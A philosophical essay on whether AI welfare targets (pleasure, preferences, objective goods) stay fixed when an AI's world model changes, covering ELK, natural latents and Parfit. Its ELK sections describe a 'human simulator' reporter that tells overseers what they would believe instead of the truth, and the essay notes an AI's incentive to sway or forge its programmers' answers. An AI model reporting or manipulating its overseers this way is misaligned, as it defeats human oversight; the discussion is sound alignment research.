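Suppose the AI's model has a single concept of loyalty, which means real care. Ruth's structure has a probability of 0.8 for the utility function that scores a history 1 if her friend is loyal and 0 otherwise. The remaining 0.2 goes to a function that is always 0. Dana doesn't care about Ruth, so the actual value of loyalty is 0. But most people with memories like Ruth's do have a friend who cares, so its expected value is 0.9. These numbers are invented.

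Preference welfare: 0.8 × 0 = 0

Belief-based welfare: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

Now the AI's model improves, and the concept of loyalty splits into acting loyally and caring. Dana acts loyally, with an expected value of 0.95, but does not care, although the expected value of her caring is 0.85. If the AI divides the old weight equally between the two new concepts, the results are:

Preference welfare: 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.4

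Belief-based welfare: 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.72

Nothing has happened to Ruth or Dana, yet Ruth's preference welfare has risen from nothing to half its maximum. An objective-list target with a weight of 0.8 on loyalty would change in the same way, since it also depends on the facts. Belief-based welfare stays exactly the same only because 0.95 and 0.85 happen to average 0.9. But it would have stayed close to 0.72 however the AI had divided the weight:

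| Weight on acting loyally | Weight on caring | Preference welfare | Belief-based welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.76 |

Dana's deception explains the difference. She behaves as a caring friend would, so Ruth has good evidence for both halves of the old concept, and their expected values differ by only 0.1. Their actual values differ as much as possible, so moving weight from one half to the other changes preference welfare ten times as much as belief-based welfare.

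The opposite can happen to someone whose friend is better than she thinks. Suppose Mara's friend keeps her secrets and would also take her in if she lost her home. Mara has seen plenty of evidence that he keeps secrets (expected value 0.95) but very little that he would take her in (expected value 0.1). If "loyal" splits into these two concepts, Mara's preference welfare is 0.8 however the AI divides the weight between them, because both are true of her friend. Her belief-based welfare depends on the division and could be anything from 0.08 to 0.76.

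So belief-based welfare is stable when a person's evidence supports all the new concepts about equally, but even then a split in the concept of belief could change it. If the AI came to distinguish what Ruth's brain encodes, what she would say and what guides her behaviour, the single figure of 0.9 might become three different figures. We also can't use this example to judge whether a target that consists of felt pleasure is stable, because loyalty doesn't appear in that target and splitting the concept of loyalty doesn't affect it. A split in the concept of feeling would affect it.

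### Which target needs which detector

An AI that promotes only the belief that one has friends must still be able to recognize friendship. To calculate the expected value of Dana's caring under Oesterheld's formula, it has to consider the possible histories that contain someone like Ruth and decide, for each one, whether the friend cares. This requires the same recognizer of real care that a preference target needs, applied to many histories instead of one. The only step the AI can skip is finding out which history is the actual one. It must also know what Ruth wants and have a way to extract her beliefs.

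| Target | What the person wants | Whether a history contains it | What she believes | How it feels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Needed | Needed for the actual history | Not in the formula, but needed to infer what she wants | Not needed |
| Belief-based hedonic | Needed | Needed for all possible histories | Needed | Not needed |
| Felt-quality hedonic | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
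| Objective list | Needed for some goods, such as achievement | Needed for the goods on the list | Needed for knowledge | Needed if the list includes pleasure |

Beliefs matter to the preference target because, as McGregor and colleagues stress, an observer can infer what someone wants from her behaviour only by knowing what she believes, and vice versa. Ruth visits Dana because she thinks Dana cares. An AI that knew Dana doesn't care, and assumed Ruth knew this too, would conclude that Ruth wanted only company. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose testing beliefs and goals together, by checking whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with it holding particular beliefs and acting optimally on them. This would at least prevent the AI from deciding what Ruth wants before considering what she believes.

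An AI that pursues pleasure as a feeling needs a function that takes a physical structure and returns how pleasant it is to be that structure. Oesterheld's model doesn't supply one, and he contrasts his formula with hedonism about raw pleasure. The formula would give the same score to two structures with the same goals and information, even if one of them felt nothing. A function for pleasantness would have to come from a theory of felt experience, and no such theory has general support.

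If Heathwood is right about pleasure, nothing is missing, because someone who wants a thing and believes she has it is thereby enjoying it. The mice with too much dopamine are a problem for this view, because when they ate sweet food they apparently got more of what they wanted without getting more pleasure. Heathwood could reply, as he did about merely behavioural desires, that only wants involving genuine attraction count. But if attraction depends partly on how things feel, an AI would need the missing function to recognize it.

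## Learned concepts and human correction as ways to keep a target fixed

Designers would have to write formulas like Oesterheld's, or the rule that counts type-6 atoms, before they knew what the AI's later models would contain. An AI could instead learn from examples, as people do, what a word such as "friendship" refers to, and learn it again whenever its model changes. If it got a new case wrong, people could correct it.

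### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), commented beneath Arbital's article that he expected learned concepts to keep up with changes in physics. His example was the word "programmer". He thought that an AI's beliefs about what the word refers to would help it choose between physical theories, and that if those beliefs did not adjust by themselves, the AI could relearn the word the same way it first learned it. On this view, only targets written by hand into a fixed ontology break in the way the atoms-only agent's did. Six months later Christiano still considered this objection serious, and said that the philosopher Nick Bostrom seemed to have reached it independently.

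Something similar happened to people when physicists discovered the atomic nucleus. Chemists could still identify carbon without anyone first having to rewrite its definition.

Relearning preserves whatever concept the AI first learned, which may not be the one its teachers intended. As with the strawberry on its pedestal, the labelled examples fit both "friendship" and "whatever the labeller would call friendship". An AI that had learned the second concept could keep it through every change in its understanding of physics and still be wrong about Dana, who fools everyone who meets her.

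### The direct translator and the human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, turned this worry into a precise problem. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. Part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts future camera footage from the footage so far and a planned sequence of actions. People then choose plans whose forecasts look good. But some plans swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with a camera. The predictor forecasts the misleading footage correctly, so it must represent the tampering somewhere internally.

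The designers therefore add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answers. At least two reporters would get all of these right:

- The direct translator works out from the predictor's internal state where the diamond is, and reports that.
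- The human simulator works out what the footage will show, then what a person watching it would believe, and reports that.

They differ only when the footage would fool a person, which is when the designers need the reporter. If the people who label the examples ever make a mistake, the human simulator does better in training because it copies the mistake.

The direct translator outputs "no" when asked whether Dana cares about Ruth, while the human simulator outputs "yes". Wentworth's pointers problem concerns what the AI should look for. In this example, the AI may already have identified the right thing, but nobody can get the AI to report it.

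Christiano and colleagues looked for training methods that would favour the direct translator, and then looked for cases where each would fail. In one method, a trusted person operates the vault herself, tries to fool her colleagues, and labels the results. This catches a reporter that imitates an ordinary onlooker, but misses one that imitates the best reasoning anyone could do with human concepts. AI assistants could teach people more science, but training may give a network knowledge faster than anyone can explain it. People could even adopt the AI's own model, but in the worst case it contains nothing corresponding to "diamond" or "robber", and they could then label only the footage.

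Another approach is to penalize complexity, which might remove the human simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world, whereas the translator needs only the correspondences between two models. However, a human world model stays the same size as the AI's model grows. If the AI comes to think in molecules, then atoms, then fields, the translation from its model to "there is a diamond in the room" may get longer each time. An ontological shift could therefore make the translator more complex than the simulator.

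A different penalty applies to reporters that rely on the last stages of the predictor's computation, where the footage appears. The paper gives a counterexample in which a robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and then goes ahead with the theft only if nobody can detect it. Once the camera is rigged, it is already clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it is. A reporter can avoid the penalty by stopping at that point and reporting what people will believe. Ruth's case may be similar, since a model could establish that she will never doubt Dana without working out Dana's motives.

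The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also ran a prize for new proposals. One group of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter can use that state as a source of random numbers to pick an arbitrary story that fits the footage.

Even a complete solution would cover only part of what a welfare target requires. Christiano and colleagues consider only straightforward questions with clear answers, and set aside borderline cases and deeply confusing situations. They chose camera tampering partly because it isn't philosophically fraught. Whether Dana cares about Ruth may be a clear enough question to qualify, but whether a given program is happy is not.

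They also describe a mismatch that would be especially bad for a preference target. An AI might make long-range forecasts using unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread through societies, without referring to what any individual believes or wants. It could still predict what individuals say, which is all a human simulator has to do.

### Where this research stands in 2026

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress within a year, either in solving the problem or in understanding why it is hard. No one has published a method that reliably produces the direct translator. A visitor's account, *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), describes the original problem as philosophically sensible but hard to turn into experiments on existing models, and reports that ARC has since changed its agenda.

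ARC now tries to explain neural networks mechanistically, which means predicting what a network will do by analysing its workings instead of running it. *Competing with sampling* dates the change to 2025, when ARC made it a goal to beat random sampling. Random sampling estimates a network's average output by running it on many random inputs. ARC wants to get a better estimate from the network's weights with the same amount of computation. A later example is estimating how much less often a chess program wins without its queen, which ARC hopes to do more accurately by analysing the program than by playing out games.

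An explanation of this kind could distinguish the two reporters. Both give correct answers in training, but for different reasons, and someone who knew why a reporter was correct could predict when it would stop being correct. Such an explanation might also help designers specify a target as the cause of something they observe. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* considers how to identify gliders in a model that contains only cells, and says the same ideas would apply to finding a strawberry in a model of quantum fields.

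That remains a long way off. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, argues that some facts have no explanation beyond the data, such as that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". If a method may leave such facts unexplained, it might also leave "the model tells the truth" unexplained, and then it would explain nothing that matters. ARC replied beneath the post in 2026 that it now leaves only facts about the outside data unexplained and expects to explain everything the network computes from them. It prefers the simplest such facts, and "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC concedes that separating the two kinds of fact still takes substantial work.

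Christiano, who returned to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) as executive director in 2026, says in *Returning to ARC* that its plan depends on two bets. The first, which he thinks very likely to be right, is that everything a computer does has a good explanation. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was. He puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10 percent. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve its estimates for simple networks with random weights. These networks haven't learned anything, so they contain no concept of a diamond or of friendship.

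### Concepts that any good model must contain

Translation would be less of a worry if different minds tended to arrive at the same concepts anyway. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that in certain conditions they have to. Alice and Bob each have a model of the same two observable things, X₁ and X₂, and their predictions about them agree. Each explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a latent variable. Alice's variable, Λ, is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

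- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ give no further information about each other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either observable is enough to work out Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the uncertainty that remains, in bits.

Their main theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's latents both satisfy mediation. Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy.

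Suppose a factory packs dice in pairs, both red or both blue, in numbered boxes. Someone takes the two dice from a box and rolls them. X₁ is the colour of the first die and the number it shows, and X₂ is the same for the second. The numbers rolled are unrelated, but the colours always match. Alice explains the match by the colour of the pair, which anyone can see from either die. Bob explains it by the box number, which has to determine the colour, because otherwise it could not explain why the dice match. Alice's concept therefore translates into Bob's. Bob's doesn't translate into hers, because many boxes contain red dice and nobody can tell from a die which box it came from.

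The "only if" half of the theorem has a short proof. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no further information about it. Alice's concept must then be a function of X₁ and, by the same reasoning, of X₂, which is what redundancy means.

Both conditions can hold approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats the process. Unless the coin is nearly fair, the two batches give the same result, and seeing one result leaves on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other. By the theorem, anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the result.

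Their standard physical example is temperature. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium can be found from any moderately large portion of it, and given the temperature, distant portions are nearly independent. This helps explain why the concept of temperature survives changes in physical theory. De Blanc's agent lost its temperature target because its designers had defined temperature by the motion of classical atoms. If they had defined it as what the portions of gas have in common, any new theory that explained the same observations would have had to contain it.

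The theorem shows that a function exists but gives no method for finding Alice's concept in Bob's model. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents. The theorem also doesn't apply if the agents' predictions about X₁ and X₂ disagree, and many pairs of observables have no natural latent.

### Evidence that networks converge

Wentworth and Lorell think that minds largely converge on the same concepts in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the candidate meanings. For AI systems, the best-known source is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* by Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola (2024), which proposes that networks approach a shared statistical model of reality as they improve. One of its tests uses captioned pictures. A vision model places each picture in its internal space,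 a language model does the same with each caption, and the researchers count how many of an item's nearest neighbours are the same in both spaces. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the score reached only about 0.16 out of 1, or roughly one shared neighbour in six. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang, Shmatikov and Morris (2025) worked with text alone. They translated one model's vectors for passages into another model's vectors, without seeing the same passage encoded by both. For some pairs of models, the translated vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

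Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley (2025) found that small networks can draw the same picture, such as a skull, while working differently inside. Some of the networks came from a website where visitors had bred pictures over many generations by picking the ones they liked, and others from ordinary training on the finished picture. Changing a single weight in the bred network could open the skull's mouth, while similar changes in the trained one distorted the whole image. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that measures of similarity between networks give larger networks higher scores partly because of their size. When they corrected for this, much of the apparent global convergence disappeared, although the items that were close neighbours in one model still tended to be close neighbours in others.

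Convergence therefore seems real but partial, and it is stronger between models of the same kind. It is also weaker evidence about welfare than about dogs or chairs. Two language models may have similar concepts of happiness because both have learned what people say about it. In that case, they have converged on the human simulator's concept.

### Whether experience, preference and friendship qualify

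Wentworth and Lorell's examples are gases, dice and coins, and they don't discuss welfare. Applying their conditions to welfare therefore requires inference, and the result depends on which observables one chooses.

The first case is experience, where X₁ is what a burnt person says and X₂ is the activity in her brain. In healthy adults, each is a decent guide to how much pain the person is in, so pain probably comes close to meeting the redundancy condition. Mediation is less certain, because fear could also affect both her words and her brain activity. Even if both conditions held, the theorem would guarantee the translation only of whatever state ties the words to the brain activity. That would include how pain feels if the feeling is nothing beyond that state. If the feeling is something further, two models could make the same predictions about every observation but differ on whether she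 feels anything, and the theorem would not help. The theorem also gives no support in the case of designed minds, because an engineer can build a system that produces the words without whatever accompanies them in humans.

Ruth's tendency to visit Dana is plausibly a natural latent, but what she wants is not. Her choices this year and her choices last year both reveal how strong the tendency is, just as two batches of flips reveal a coin's bias. But Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational Ruth, who dislikes the visits and always picks the worse option, has exactly the same tendency. No batch of choices can distinguish the two Ruths, so the choices don't redundantly reveal what she wants, which is what a preference target needs. Brain data might restore that redundancy. The objects of her preferences would have to qualify separately as natural latents, which warmth probably does and the peace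 of a grandfather's ghost does not.

In friendship, reliability should translate well, because any few months of Dana's conduct show that she is reliable. The same conduct does not establish that she cares. Suppose that 85 percent of friends who behave as Dana does really care. Her conduct then leaves about 0.61 bits of uncertainty about whether she does, ten times what Carol had about her coin. Most friendships provide more evidence, such as what a friend gives up when nobody will know, and care may be close to a natural latent over all of it. An AI would therefore be likely to have some concept of care, but to tell whether Dana cares, it would need observations that Ruth never makes.

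### When a concept splinters

Armstrong asks what to do when a concept fails to carry over from an old model to a new one. He calls this failure "model splintering": features that always went together in the old model no longer do in the new one, so the concept loses its clear meaning. He uses "concept extrapolation" to mean extending the concept the way the people who use it would want.

He and his colleagues have illustrated this with photographs of faces. In training, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" printed on it and every sad face has "SAD". Then the AI sees smiling faces marked "SAD". The training labels fit two concepts, one about faces and one about words, and the AI should at least notice both. A sensible AI would look for several interpretations that agree on the old cases and disagree on the new ones. It could then ask which one was meant or act in a way that is acceptable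 under all of them.

Armstrong and colleagues tested an agent built on these ideas in *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023). CoinRun is a video game in which the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin is always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go to the right end" earn the same reward. When the coin is somewhere else, an ordinary agent tends to run past it to the end. They report that their agent went for the coin, although it received no new information about rewards in the changed levels.

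This shows that an agent can sometimes recover the intended goal without further labels. But CoinRun has two obvious candidates for the goal, and everyone agrees which is right. For pleasure, the candidates include smiling, reports of pleasure, activity in the brain's opioid hotspots and the broadcast of information through a workspace. An AI could use the same method to find cases where one of these is present without another, but it could not learn from those cases, however many it saw, which one its designers should care about.

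*Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a related puzzle. Suppose an AI trained on a small set of purely factual questions could reliably extend human concepts to new cases, and that doing so required understanding human values. Where would that understanding have come from, if no one put it in the examples? A commenter replies that people learn each other's concepts from very few examples and can tell when someone has "got it". This is true, but people begin with similar brains and interests, so the examples don't have to supply everything.

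### What asking can settle

The remaining option is for the AI to ask people which meaning they intended. Arbital recommends this over optimizing a weighted mix of the candidate meanings, especially when those meanings call for different plans. How useful the answer is depends on whether the AI is asking people to make a decision or state a fact.

Many questions about a preference target call for decisions, and Ruth can decide what she wants even if she can't tell whether she has it. People can also decide whether an objective list should count joined brains or a tireless chatbot as friendship. But the list applies to everyone, so no one person's answer settles the matter, and people may keep disagreeing. Whether Dana cares is still a question of fact, and people can get it wrong.

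Of the three targets, pleasure leaves people the least to decide. Designers can say whether they meant phenomenal consciousness or whatever brain state people are in when they call something pleasant. The remaining question is which systems have it. People can report on their own experience, and researchers can calibrate tests on those reports, but a vote on whether a grid of logic gates feels bliss would only record opinions. If there is no fact of the matter about some systems, people would have to decide how to treat them, but no one can tell which systems those are.

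People also have to know what to ask. In one example from alignment researchers, a robot surgeon turns someone's pet dog into its own mirror image, molecule by molecule. Every organ works, and an owner who asks whether the dog is healthy is told that it is. But the molecules in living things have a particular handedness, so the reversed dog can't use any food on Earth and starves. Doing the same to a diamond would make no difference to anyone. To know that only the dog's case needs a warning, the AI must already understand a good deal about why people value dogs.

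One response is that the AI need not classify everything. It could answer "ambiguous" when unsure and choose plans whose outcomes are clearly good. This seems wise for an AI looking after ordinary people, and it would rule out both mirrored dogs and joined brains. It works less well if unfamiliar minds already exist. An AI that is unsure whether the programs in a data centre are suffering can't avoid the question, because leaving them running and switching them off are both choices about them.

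### Finding the people to ask

An AI that asks its programmers about its target must also be able to identify them. Yudkowsky points out in Arbital that an ontological shift can make it unclear what "programmer" refers to, as well as what the target refers to. Designers could avoid this by tying the questions to a particular keyboard or webcam, but the AI would then defer to whatever came through that device, including input it had forged itself, and could not switch to a new webcam. If designers define the programmers more generally, the AI has to recognize them in each new model of the world, so the problem of ontology identification recurs for the programmers.

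Christiano's objection is most convincing here. Programmers are macroscopic, long-lived and well documented. Their code, their messages and their colleagues' memories all point to the same few people, so by Wentworth and Lorell's conditions "the people who wrote this program" should translate far more reliably than "pleasure". Arbital similarly suggests that an AI might be able to search any model for the agents who caused its code.

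Even if an AI has found the right people, it has a reason to influence their answers when its target is whatever they say it is. Arbital therefore calls for a proof that the AI has no incentive to arrange the world so that its target comes out a particular way. It also calls for the AI to treat the boundaries of the target as a historical fact, fixed before the AI acts. This suits a question about what the designers meant by "diamond", but it suits a preference target less well, because Ruth can change her mind and an AI that treated her wishes as historical would keep serving the old ones.

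Arbital suggests that designers may be able to avoid much of the problem in practice, at least for a limited AI whose updates people can read. If most updates don't change the important levels of the AI's model, or state how the new terms relate to the old ones, the programmers can rebind the target themselves each time. They would have to keep up with every change, and Christiano and colleagues thought large networks might become harder to understand as they reach and surpass human abilities.

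## The three targets compared under the same ontological shifts

There doesn't seem to be a published ranking of hedonic, preference and objective-list targets by how well they survive an ontological shift. Such a ranking would help designers who expect to rebind a target by hand predict which kind will give the most trouble. The nearest comparisons have other purposes. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) examines whether AI systems could have welfare of their own under each of the three theories. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) weighs people's preferences against their objective interests as things for an AI to serve. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes all three theories and some difficulties with each.

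A fair comparison must test all three targets against the same discoveries. An AI might conclude that phenomenal consciousness, as people usually conceive it, does not exist, or that nearly all matter has experience. It might find that there is often no fact about what an agent prefers, that persons can be copied, merged and divided, or that our world is a simulation. For each discovery, we can ask whether a target still refers to anything, how many candidate meanings remain, how much the best outcomes under those meanings differ, and whether anyone could notice and correct a mistake.

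### If phenomenal consciousness is not what it seems

If illusionists are right, a hedonic target that refers to phenomenal feeling refers to nothing. Its designers might instead aim at whatever state people are really in when they call something pleasant. Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience*, argues that reference is then still a problem, in a different form. If materialism is true, experience is at best the physical or functional process that most closely tracks our introspective judgements. Human brains may contain one such process, but an octopus has something that resembles it in some respects and differs in others, from the overall organization down to the cells.

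We can't use the introspective picture to settle whether the resemblance is close enough, because nothing strictly fits that picture, even in humans. The octopus presumably has no such picture of its own. Kammerer concludes that in some cases people will have to decide whether to call the octopus's state conscious, and that complete knowledge of its brain would not help. He also expects several natural kinds to fit the human process equally well, including at least one neural kind and one functional kind. If he is right, we can't settle the question by saying that "experience" refers to the natural kind the human process belongs to, wherever it occurs, as "water" refers to a natural kind.

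The hedonic target therefore has either no referent or too many. The best outcome could differ greatly between candidates, since one might favour living tissue and another software. Dung, in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, thinks that sentience can still determine moral status if the indeterminacy is moderate. That helps with animals such as mice, but an optimizer would have a reason to fill the world with unclear cases if they took fewer resources to produce. Levy (2024), in *Consciousness ain't all that*, argues that we should take seriously the view that functional properties are what make a being matter morally, and that phenomenal consciousness may contribute relatively little. An AI could rebind its target to those properties, but it would then be promoting something other than what the hedonist had in mind.

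This discovery is less of a problem for the preference target. Kammerer mentions that some researchers would, for now, base animal ethics on something less disputed than sentience, notably whether animals get what they want. However, if only desires that involve felt attraction count, as Heathwood's view may imply, the preference target has the same gap.

If nothing is phenomenally conscious, an objective-list target loses pleasure and aesthetic experience but apparently keeps knowledge, friendship and health. However, Lee argues in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter* that phenomenal consciousness is what makes something a welfare subject, the kind of thing that can be better or worse off. If he is right, Ruth's knowledge and friendships benefit nobody in a world without phenomenal consciousness.

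### If nearly all matter has experience

Panpsychism is the view that consciousness is fundamental and widespread. Gottlieb and Fischer (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Panpsychism*, consider a popular version that starts from a gap in physics, which describes what mass and charge do but not what they are in themselves. According to this version, mass and charge are simple forms of experience, and human experience is made out of them. An electron would then have experiences, although they may be very unlike anything a person feels.

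Gottlieb and Fischer doubt that we can safely assume even electrons feel neither pleasure nor pain. They imagine that Jane falls downstairs and breaks a bone. Panpsychists want to be able to derive Jane's pain from her particles' experiences and arrangement, since they criticize materialists for failing to provide this kind of derivation. It is hard to see how the derivation could work unless the particles' experiences were themselves in some way pleasant or unpleasant.

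A hedonic target would then refer to far more than its designers expected. A human body contains about 2 × 10²⁸ electrons. Even if each one's experience were only 10⁻²⁰ times as intense as the person's, together they would count for 200 million times as much as the person. Gottlieb and Fischer nevertheless conclude that it isn't clear whether panpsychism has any practical consequences. One reason to agree is that an electron's mass and charge never change. If its experience depends only on those, the electrons add the same amount to the value of every plan that leaves the same particles in existence, and an AI can ignore them when choosing between those plans. But if their experience also depends on how they move or combine, an AI could do more for electrons than for people, yet it would have no way of learning what is good for an electron, and nobody could check its work by asking one.

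A preference target hardly changes under panpsychism. Physics predicts an electron's behaviour without reference to goals, so an electron wouldn't count as an agent under Dennett's test or Orseau's. The target would change if unpleasantness were explained as a kind of unfulfilled desire, because an electron in pain would then have desires. Gottlieb and Fischer point out that panpsychists have little reason to accept this explanation, since they generally deny that experience can be explained in other terms.

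If electrons have experiences, they could have some of the goods on an objective list but not others. They would have pleasure if their experiences are pleasant, and they might have knowledge too. Gottlieb and Fischer describe Grey, a being whose only experience is of a uniform grey field. Some philosophers hold that having an experience is itself a way of knowing something. If they are right, Grey has a little knowledge, and so does an electron. Rice's list requires meaningful knowledge, which would probably exclude both. Electrons would not have friendship, because they don't care about one another.

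Designers can fix only part of this problem by making decisions. *If Panpsychism Is True, Then What?* separates three questions: which things are conscious, what sort of consciousness matters for moral status, and what sort each thing has. Designers can take a position on the second, but the first and third would remain questions of fact that no one knows how to investigate.

### If there is often no fact about what an agent prefers

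A hedonic target would survive this discovery unless pleasure consists in getting what one wants. But the discovery would undermine much existing work, since *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the preference-based approach as dominant in both the theory and practice of AI alignment.

One observer may describe a smoker as wanting to quit, while another describes him as wanting to smoke. An AI pursuing preference satisfaction then has two candidate targets whose best outcomes conflict. It would hide his cigarettes under the first description and buy him more under the second.

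But the indeterminacy may be limited. Both observers agree that the smoker doesn't want to be robbed or to lose his daughter. An AI could follow the rule of ranking two plans only when their order is the same under every reasonable description of him, and leave the other choices to him. This works only if the designers have already excluded the anti-rational description, under which he wants the opposite of everything he pursues, because it reverses every ordinary ranking. The AI also couldn't treat the smoker's own answers as evidence of a hidden fact, since saying that he wants to quit may be what makes it true.

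Fletcher's list would not avoid the problem, because every good on it involves an attitude. If there is no fact about what people care about or aim at, there is no fact about friendship or achievement either. There would still be facts about health, and about some of the capabilities that *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* discusses as a basis for objective interests, following the economist Amartya Sen. On this approach, welfare comes from a person's ability to do certain central things. Whether she could read a newspaper or walk to a clinic doesn't depend on whether she wants to.

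### If persons can be copied, merged and divided

Suppose a surgeon transplants each half of Ruth's brain into a new body just like her old one, and both patients wake up with her memories and character. Parfit called his version of this case My Division, and *Parfitian or Buddhist Reductionism?* explains why it is puzzling. It seems wrong to say that Ruth has died, since people can survive the loss of half their brain. Choosing either patient as Ruth would be arbitrary, and they cannot both be Ruth, because they are two people.

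In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that such questions may have no answer even when all the facts are known. He compared persons to clubs. In his example, a club stops meeting, and some years later a few of its members start a club with the same name and rules. If nothing in the old rules covers this case, it is neither true nor false that the club is the same one, but anyone who knows how the members behaved knows everything there is to know. Parfit called such questions empty. He held that a person's existence likewise consists in a brain, a body and a series of physical and mental events, a view he called reductionism.

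Parfit also argued that what matters in survival is Relation R, not identity. Relation R consists of psychological connections, such as memories and intentions, and overlapping chains of them. In his Branch-Line Case, someone is about to die, but a replica with the same psychology will live for another forty years. This is nearly as bad as ordinary death if identity is what matters, but about as good as ordinary survival if Relation R is. An AI that accepted Parfit's view would rebind "Ruth's survival" to Relation R and count the operation as no great loss.

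The philosopher Mark Johnston attacked the reasoning behind this step in *Human Concerns without Superlative Selves* (1997). According to *Parfitian or Buddhist Reductionism?*, he attributed to Parfit the principle that if one fact consists in certain others, only those others can matter. If materialism is true and every fact consists in facts about particles, this principle implies that nothing matters, because particles do not matter in themselves.

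Parfit replied by limiting the principle to cases where the connection is purely conceptual. A copse, for example, is just a small group of trees, so someone who knows about the trees learns nothing new from hearing that there is a copse. He thought persons were related to their bodies and psychologies in the same way, whereas nobody could learn everything about a person just by knowing about particles. Johnston answered that reflection on concepts alone cannot establish reductionism about persons. Parfit seems to have agreed to some extent, since he thought that good evidence of reincarnation would have counted against reductionism. In a later paper, *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*, he also withdrew his claim that one could fully describe reality without saying that people exist.

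Johnston's objection applies to all three targets, since pleasures, wishes and friendships presumably consist in other facts too. An AI that shifted its concern to the underlying facts at every scientific reduction would end up caring about nothing. Johnston proposed that a thing's value need not be the sum of the values of its parts, as a painting can be precious although its paint and canvas are not. An AI could then learn what persons are made of and still care about persons.

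The operation itself is easiest to handle with a hedonic target, which adds up experiences regardless of whose they are. The AI still has to count the subjects, but it doesn't need to know which of them, if either, is Ruth.

A preference target needs more repair. Two patients now remember wanting Dana to care about them, and Dana has only ever known one Ruth. Parfit's Success Theory counts only a person's desires about her own life, and there may now be no fact about which life is Ruth's. Copying also makes it unclear how much weight a wish should have. If everyone's wish counts equally, and Ruth wants a park while two neighbours want a car park, the AI should build the car park. If someone then makes two copies of Ruth, three people will want a park, and the designers must decide whether to count that as three wishes or one.

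An AI that pursues the goods on an objective list may need to decide about each one separately. Both patients know what Ruth knew, so knowledge causes little trouble. It is less clear whether both wrote her novel, whether both share in her friendships, or whether the good of life has ended, continued or doubled. Even without surgery, where the good of life begins and ends depends on what we are. Sauchelli's *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* contrasts animalism, on which each of us is a human organism, with the psychological approach, on which each of us is something like a mind. If machines keep a body alive after its mental life has permanently ended, an animalist may say that one of us is still there, while a defender of the psychological approach will say that one of us has gone.

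### If our world is a simulation

Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, argues that discovering we have always lived in a simulation would not make most of our beliefs false, although it seems the most destructive of the five discoveries. Someone who learned this should conclude, he says, that physical processes consist of computation, that beings outside our space and time created the world, and that her mind lies outside physical space but interacts with it. Tables could still exist if all of these claims were true. They would turn out to consist of bits, much as they turned out to obey quantum mechanics.

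Chalmers's reason is that words get their reference from the things we are connected to. When someone who has always lived in a simulation thinks that she has hair, her word "hair" refers to the virtual hair she has dealt with, so her belief is true. The atoms-only agent lacked such a connection. If its designers had tied "carbon" to whatever lies behind the samples it had learned from, it could have gone on valuing our diamonds after concluding that they were patterns in a simulation, though it would still have had to find them in its new model. Chalmers accepts that there may be no precise set of bits that is a particular chair, just as there may be no precise part of the quantum wavefunction that is the chair.

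He doubts that "friend" changes its reference as easily as "hair" does. He prefers to say that someone in a simulation has friends in our ordinary sense, as long as they are conscious. They would be if each had a mind outside the simulation, or if computation is enough for consciousness. All three targets therefore broadly survive, but an AI would have one more reason to ask whether the people it meets have minds, and for a hedonic target, a mistake about this would matter most.

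The details depend on when the simulation began. Chalmers imagines a person who was connected to one only yesterday and thinks she is in a casino in Las Vegas. Her words still refer to things in the world where she has spent her life, so her belief is false. This case is close to Nozick's experience machine, and the three theories divide over it in the same way. In another case, the simulation and everyone in it are new, with memories of a past that never happened. Ruth and a friend who really cared about her would then have no shared history, so an AI whose definition of friendship required one would find no friends in that world, at least until people had spent some time together.

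Some wishes would also be hard to interpret. Someone who shares Nozick's wish for contact with a deeper reality would have to ask herself whether a world made by programmers could satisfy it.

### The results side by side

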